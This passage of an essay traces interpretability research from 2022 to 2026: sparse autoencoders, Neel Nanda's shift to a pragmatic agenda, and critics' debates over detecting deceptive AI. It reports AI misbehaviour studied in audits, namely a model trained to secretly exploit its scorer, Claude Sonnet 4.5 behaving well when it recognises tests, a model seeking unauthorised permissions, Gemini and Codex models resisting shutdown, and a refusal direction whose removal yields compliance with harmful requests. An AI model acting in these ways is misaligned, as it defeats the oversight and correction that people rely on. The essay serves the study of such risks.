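Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought DeepMind had drawn the wrong lesson. Marks argued that even a perfect SAE, one that broke activations into understandable features with nothing missing, might not produce probes that generalise better. In Marks's view, the experiment tested whether classifiers do better when they rely on a few sensible concepts. A negative result would count against using interpretability for this task, whatever the method, and Marks had seen little reason to expect it to help there anyway.

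Nanda replied that this experiment was not his only reason for changing his mind. Several attempts to use SAEs for downstream tasks had failed, including other groups' attempts to steer models and make them forget knowledge. SAEs also had defects such as feature absorption, in which a feature for words beginning with S may fail to activate on "snake" because a more specific snake feature activates instead. The few successes seemed niche or concerned only discovery. "If SAEs are awesome," he wrote, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases". He added that he would have been content with SAEs that came close to the linear probes, but the size of the gap suggested that they had missed the right concepts.

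Marks accepted much of this but thought some of it should lower expectations of interpretability as a whole, because when a simple classifier does a job well, there is less need for any tool that looks inside the model. Marks counted most linear probes as simple classifiers, since their users never examine the direction the probe has learned. Conmy, who had worked on the harmful-intent test, said he had become less optimistic about interpretability more broadly. Marks seems right about the single experiment, but the lost information and the defects are specific to SAEs, and Nanda's argument does not depend on the probing result.

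They also disagreed about where interpretability could help. Marks favoured cases where nobody has data separating the good behaviour from the bad. An earlier study by Marks and colleagues used a classifier that had learned to guess people's professions partly from their gender, because the two were correlated in its training data. A person looked through its SAE features and removed those about gender, without new labelled examples. Later work showed that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks concluded that the example was easier than it had seemed, but still thought the method could work where no such shortcut exists. Another participant doubted that such cases would arise often if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

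The most favourable case for SAEs in 2025 came from another study that Marks led, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Anthropic researchers trained a model to secretly pursue the goal of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers. Four teams that did not know the goal then investigated the model. Three teams found it, using SAEs, conversations with the model and searches of its training data. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed to find it.

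This is much closer to the auditing Nanda had hoped for in 2022 than a test on labelled prompts is. It does not show that SAEs were necessary, because the successful teams could also read the training data. In a follow-up, the researchers found that semantic search, which finds texts by their meaning and takes little compute, was a good substitute for searching the data with SAE features. Marks cited this as a reason to think interpretability is less necessary than expected. But the model had learned its goal from documents that described that goal, and a real model might acquire a bad goal without any such documents for a search to find.

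### Evidence since the change of priorities

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (mid-2025) offers a way to reconcile the good and bad results. It argues that SAEs are suited to finding concepts nobody has thought to look for, but poorly suited to acting on concepts people can already name. This fits most of the evidence, since the question-mark feature was a discovery, while harmful intent was a known concept for which researchers could collect labels.

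Later tests raised doubts about whether SAEs find the right concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data from features they had chosen, so they could check which ones an SAE recovered. The SAEs accounted for 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 9% of the true features. This is possible because an SAE that merges two features may still reproduce the data well when they occur together. The researchers also found that on real activations, which may have a different structure, SAEs with parts fixed at random values did nearly as well as fully trained ones on standard measures, including how easily people or AI models could explain the features.

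A possible reason is that some concepts are not separate directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that SAEs poorly recover concepts that lie along curves or surfaces in the activations. Language models place numbers on a helix, for example. A dictionary of separate directions can represent pieces of the helix without showing that they belong together.

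Not all of the negative results held up. On AxBench, a benchmark from early 2025, SAEs did much worse than simple baselines at steering, which means changing a model's activations to change what it writes. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found that SAEs can beat simple baselines at steering, and described their work as a partial rebuttal. Their finding also counts against a strict division between using SAEs to discover unknown concepts and using them to act on known ones, since steering usually starts from a known concept.

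Anthropic meanwhile continued to use SAEs to investigate its models. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes the company's study of cases in which Claude Mythos Preview tried to gain permissions it had not been given. SAE features for security risks and unsafe code were active during these attempts. Suppressing them made the model more aggressive, apparently because those concepts had been restraining it. The SAE made this test possible, and the result kept the researchers from wrongly concluding that the features were causing the behavior.

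### Was the enthusiasm premature?

In early 2024 researchers had good reasons to study SAEs. The method had found understandable features in small models, and nobody knew whether it would work in large ones. A test with poor SAEs would also have settled little, because supporters could have blamed a negative result on the training. DeepMind's comparison was convincing partly because the team had already built good SAEs and tried to improve them.

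But Casper had criticised the lack of comparisons in May 2024, before Gemma Scope came out. The same month, Makelov, Lange and Nanda warned that researchers could not easily measure how well SAEs worked without knowing a model's true features, and proposed comparing SAEs with dictionaries built from labelled concepts. The harmful-intent test needed only a few thousand prompts and some simple classifiers. Nanda's team could have run a rough version on a smaller model before training hundreds of SAEs, and a poor result would have been a reason to invest more slowly.

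It is therefore fair to call the amount the field invested, including Nanda's team, "premature". Nanda's public conduct fits the word "hype" less well. He opened a market that could have embarrassed him, gave a talk in December 2024 on the method's biggest problems (Nanda (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders*) and published the negative results with his team. Garriga-Alonso now thinks people have overcorrected, concluding from these results that SAEs do not work and that researchers should turn to something else.

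## From full understanding to practical use, 2023 to 2026

Casper wanted interpretability tools that engineers would choose to use. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught courses on AI safety in France, doubted that even far better tools would do much to prevent a catastrophe. He had once followed a talk on the dangers of AI with an introduction to interpretability, and someone asked him what the point of interpretability was. In August 2023 he published *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, which goes through Nanda's longlist and rejects most of it. Nanda gave him feedback on the essay.

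Segerie's main concern was auditing for deception. Nanda had suggested that researchers might catch a deceptive model even if they could inspect only random parts of it. But Segerie could not see how the kind of findings researchers had made, such as how GPT-2 chooses between two names in a sentence, would expose a lie. He also did not think anyone could sort features into safe and dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a dangerous model or to one that simply recognises guns, and a model might deceive people through a combination of parts that all look harmless.

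Segerie also borrowed an argument from the safety researcher Evan Hubinger. A robot that cleans a factory has no plan for what it would do in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan to do so, but still do it when the chance comes. In that case, inspectors would find no such plan beforehand, even if they could read all of the model's thoughts. This is Segerie's most serious objection, because better tools would not remove it. Researchers would have to put the model in situations where it seems to have a chance to seize power, and examine its internals then.

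Segerie thought more direct methods existed for most of Nanda's goals. Nanda had cited induction heads as evidence that models can gain abilities suddenly. Segerie pointed out that researchers could see the sudden gain by repeatedly testing during training whether the model could copy a random sequence. Researchers had also observed grokking before Nanda explained it. To detect deception, Segerie favoured reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and making sure that future models kept reasoning in plain English.

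The researcher Richard Ngo replied that nobody can foresee what a breakthrough will make possible, and that Galileo could hardly have justified astronomy by its practical uses. Segerie answered that this argument would excuse any research from scrutiny. Hubinger agreed that detecting deception with interpretability would be very hard, but he thought the alternatives were even harder, because a deceptive model need not write down its deception in any readable form. The strength of his argument therefore depended on how much models would reveal in their written reasoning.

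Around the end of 2024, Segerie took back some of his claims. He wrote that "out of reach" had been a little too strong for auditing deception, and that he had probably been wrong about interpretability being harmful. SAEs had worked better than he expected, and so had simple probes for hidden bad behaviour. But he still could not name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical task on a realistic model, and he noted that the first major audits for deception had studied behaviour. A few months later, DeepMind published negative results on SAEs, whose success had been one of his main reasons for changing his mind.

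### How much an explanation has to explain

In December 2023 Nanda debated the value of the field with Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a safety organisation that had also done interpretability research. In the published exchange, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one of the critics says Segerie's essay dissuaded him from writing a similar one, though he thought it was too pessimistic about simpler ways of using a model's internals.

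The critics asked how much of a model's performance the existing explanations accounted for. They estimated that replacing an induction head with code that strictly continues repeated phrases would recover perhaps 10 to 20% of the performance lost by removing the head. Nanda's best counterexample was a head in GPT-2 Small, studied by his students, that stops the model from copying earlier words too readily. That description accounted for 77% of the head's effect, but a more specific version accounted for only 30 to 40%.

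Greenblatt thought an explanation of a large model should account for about 99% of its performance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that guessing words by their frequency gives a loss of 7.0, GPT-3.5 has a loss of 2.1 and GPT-4 has a loss of 2.0. GPT-3.5 then achieves 98% of GPT-4's improvement over guessing (4.9 out of 5.0). An explanation that accounts for 98% of GPT-4's performance could therefore leave out everything that makes it better than GPT-3.5, including its new abilities, which are the most likely to be dangerous.

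Nanda called this "a compelling point" but did not accept the threshold. He thought GPT-4's advantage came mostly from a few crucial places where it is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, so researchers could concentrate on those. The critics suggested that he test this by trying to explain 80% of a large model's advantage on a task that small models cannot do. They expected him to fail, and he was not very hopeful either. He said he would be notably less optimistic about the field if he came to believe it needed 99%, because he expected models to be "a big stack of boring heuristics".

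Average performance is a poor measure for this purpose. If a model deceives people once in a million answers, removing that behaviour barely changes its average performance, so an explanation could pass Greenblatt's test and still miss the deception. An explanation that accounts for very little of the performance could also include it. Nanda's partial explanations are therefore more useful than the percentages suggest, but a guarantee of safety is even harder to obtain.

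The critics did not think interpretability could rule out deceptive alignment. The deception might be in whatever part of the model researchers had not explained. Even if they translated the whole model into a huge readable program, its parts might interact in ways nobody foresaw. The tools would also be hard to test. If researchers build deceptive test models using only limited methods, such as training on examples of deceptive answers, those models may be much easier to catch than real ones. If researchers can use any method, they can design models that defeat the tools, even though a real deceptive model might never be able to.

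One critic therefore doubted that good results from interpretability would ever lower his estimated odds that a model was deceptive by more than tenfold. For someone who starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, a tenfold reduction gives odds of 1 to 40, or about 2.4%. That would be valuable, but few people would accept a 2.4% chance that a very powerful system is deceiving them. Finding deception might be easier than ruling it out, since a single input that makes the model try to take over would be strong evidence. Nanda shared some of this pessimism and thought listing all of a model's features to show that none was deceptive would require something like 99.9%.

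They reached no agreement, but Nanda raised several practical questions he was giving his students, including why models refuse some requests. One of those students, Andy Arditi, led a study that gave a partial answer. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the team found a single direction in a model's activations that represents refusal. Removing that direction makes the model comply with harmful requests. The finding explains only a small part of what the model does, but it yields a strong, testable prediction.

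### No guarantees from any method

By May 2025 Nanda had accepted much of the critics' case. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had just published an essay on the urgency of interpretability. He suggested that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks. Nanda replied with *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He first presented it as an answer to the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception, then added a correction because Amodei had not gone quite that far. Nanda said he used to believe the claim himself.

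The belief rests on the argument from his longlist that a model can fake its answers more easily than its thoughts. Nanda now called this "an isolated demand for rigor", because it holds tests of behaviour to a standard that interpretability cannot meet either. Interpretability tools introduce their own errors, and researchers can't show that they have missed nothing. He suggested that a highly reliable method might be one with a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he did not expect any current line of research to provide one for AI far more intelligent than people.

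Nanda still wanted companies to use interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards. If its mistakes differ from those of other methods, a deceptive model has to get past both interpretability and those methods. It would also be worth having even if it worked only on the first very powerful systems. Even for those systems, though, it was probably not his first choice, because he thought monitoring the chain of thought would bring easier gains, as Segerie had argued two years before. He allowed, however, that large numbers of AI researchers might make breakthroughs he could not predict.

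Shlegeris agreed with most of the post and said the emphasis on interpretability had dismayed him for years. But he relied less than Nanda on chains of thought, because future models may reason in a form that people cannot read. Another reader thought outputs might be less trustworthy in commercial models than in experiments. Companies train chatbots heavily to sound friendly, so a chatbot may learn to say reassuring things without a matching change in its internals. Nanda agreed in principle. The possibility of such a mismatch remains one of the better reasons to look inside models, and checking for it does not require understanding them completely.

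One commenter proposed that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out the rest, including any hidden deception. Nanda replied that the part they understood would still contain a long tail of small rules that each made sense alone but whose combined effect nobody could predict. He was more worried that nobody would understand that much of a model.

In the 80,000 Hours interview that July, Nanda described the change as going from a low chance that interpretability is "an incredibly big deal" to a high chance that it is a "medium big deal". He compared a guarantee that a model will not deceive anyone to a guarantee that a particular person will never betray you. In his introduction, Wiblin said that Nanda's most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

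Another reason Nanda gave, which had less to do with deception, was that researchers in the field easily fool themselves. In one of his own earlier studies, he had started with a hypothesis about how a small network worked and found what looked like good evidence for it, but later research showed that he was partly wrong. He also cited a better-known example, in which another group edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then gave directions to Rome, as if the edit had replaced the old fact. But if someone mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model might also answer "Rome". The edit had apparently overridden the old fact without removing it. Nanda had come to trust results more when they helped someone do a real task.

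### Proxy tasks and simple methods

That preference became his team's policy in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim and now recommended starting with a goal that would help make very advanced AI safe, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. Researchers should then choose a proxy task, a task on today's models that measures progress toward that goal. They should try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the chain of thought, and develop new ones only if those fail. They could still explore out of curiosity, but they should set a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that confirms what they think they have found.

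The main example came from Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. This was partly because the model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Jack Lindsey's team derived a direction for "this is a test" from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%, and SAEs, which the field had worked on for years, did no better than this method.

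This was a useful result on a model a company was about to release, and it came from people used to working with activations. The 8% figure is uncertain because, as Google DeepMind acknowledges, the direction might also represent concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case changing it would cause some of the bad behaviour it seems to uncover. The team did not think this had happened. The correction was also only partial, so the true rate could be higher.

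In another example, Nanda's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its chain of thought and concluded that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They did not need to look at its activations. The explanation may not cover other models, since the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

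The post credits Casper, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and others with making many of its points earlier. It also admits "significant tactical errors" in the team's 2024 SAE work, when the team measured how accurately SAEs reproduced activations without knowing what level of accuracy would be useful.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott had gone further in May 2025, arguing that the field should stop trying to explain AI models from neurons and circuits up, because the models are complex systems, which scientists usually study from the top down. Hendrycks favoured representation engineering, which finds and changes high-level concepts in a model's activations without explaining the parts underneath. When Nanda's team announced its new policy, Hendrycks thanked him for being open about it ("Most people pivot quietly") but called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". He blamed a culture of "genius worship"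 around Chris Olah, so this part of his criticism was not aimed mainly at Nanda.

The direction that Lindsey's team subtracted is the kind of tool Hendrycks had recommended. Unlike Hendrycks, Nanda judges methods by their results, whether they are top-down or bottom-up. He still regards reverse-engineering as one of several approaches that might work, and says he would welcome a complicated method that clearly worked.

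### Has Nanda given up too much?

Ngo, who had defended interpretability against Segerie, used much the same argument against Nanda. In a comment on the December post, he wrote that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would prove useful within ten years. He saw the post as part of a wider retreat in AI safety from trying to understand intelligence, writing that "everyone sure seems to have given up". He later added that Nanda's approach was still more principled than most of the work he had in mind.

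Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from incremental work. Nanda agreed, saying he did not expect anything to "solve" alignment but thought that many partial measures could greatly reduce the risk. Ngo still objected that partial measures can also do harm, and that without a principled understanding people would have to rely on luck.

In the post, the team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and says its members disagree about how much of it to do. It argues that because most researchers already prefer to follow their curiosity, one more practical project should do more good than one more exploratory project. This is reasonable if the team is right about what most researchers do, which it admits is hard to tell. The examples of Newton and Darwin don't settle the question, because people who followed their curiosity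 and found nothing are mostly forgotten.

Nanda's early work is a better test of the new policy. The post sets a higher standard for studies of toy models because they may turn up quirks that do not generalise. The addition study would easily meet the requirement for testable predictions, but Nanda would have struggled to name the safety problem it was a step towards solving. A strict version of the policy might have stopped both that study and the toy-model work on induction heads, although both led to findings that carried over to larger models. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts gives other examples of understanding that proved useful later, such as a 2013 method for explaining image classifiers that its inventors used to build a better classifier, but his examples mostly concern making AI more capable.

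Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the original aim of full understanding within days of Nanda's post. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Gao wrote that reports of its death "have been greatly exaggerated". He argued that a mechanistic explanation makes it much easier to work out what is really going on, and pointed to progress in finding circuits that are simpler and more faithful to the model. His own team trains networks in which most of the parameters are zero, so that each step involves only a few parts. Nanda's team had already said that such networks showed some progress but no sign of becoming efficient enough for the most advanced models. One reader of Gao's post asked what full understanding would make possible besides debugging. Without an answer, it will be hard to judge whether a partial success is worth the resources it takes.

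In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), a critic who writes as Yogesh objected to the new policy on different grounds. Yogesh argues that researchers who look inside models take on extra work and then have to compete with methods that don't require it. As a result, the projects that survive are those that outperform these methods, whether or not they explain anything. The post's examples include tools that answer questions about a model's activations in ordinary language. Yogesh writes that such a tool may be useful, "but usefulness is not the same as understanding", and that the thoughts it reports may be made up.

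Nanda's team had anticipated part of this objection. A proxy task, such as finding a goal deliberately hidden in a model or predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour, can itself test understanding, as long as the task is hard to pass without it. The team conceded that the hidden-goal audit did not fully meet this condition, because searching the training data could be enough to find the goal.

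### Audits in 2026

A larger auditing benchmark followed in 2026, with 56 models and 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, did best. By the standard Nanda now recommends, this counts against most interpretability tools and in favour of asking models well-chosen questions. It also fits what Segerie predicted. But the researchers had planted the behaviours, so Greenblatt and Shlegeris's worry about artificial examples applies. If commercial models have had far more training in sounding harmless than the test models had, such tests may overstate how well black-box tools would work on commercial models.

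Anthropic's natural language autoencoders gave a more encouraging result the same year. One model describes another model's activations in ordinary sentences, and a third uses the description to reconstruct the activations. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate. In an audit, these descriptions helped investigators more than the baselines did. Yogesh distrusts this kind of tool, with some reason, because a description can carry enough information to reconstruct the activations and still contain false statements. An investigator in an audit can treat a description as a lead and check it against the model's behaviour, but someone who wanted to certify a model as safe because no description mentioned deception would have no such check.

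Nanda's own team has meanwhile moved partly away from studying circuits. In informal updates that Engels co-wrote in 2026, the team traced many of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to supervised fine-tuning, the stage of training when a model learns to imitate example answers. The researchers then looked at removing some of those examples, a way to change the model's behaviour without finding the circuit behind it.
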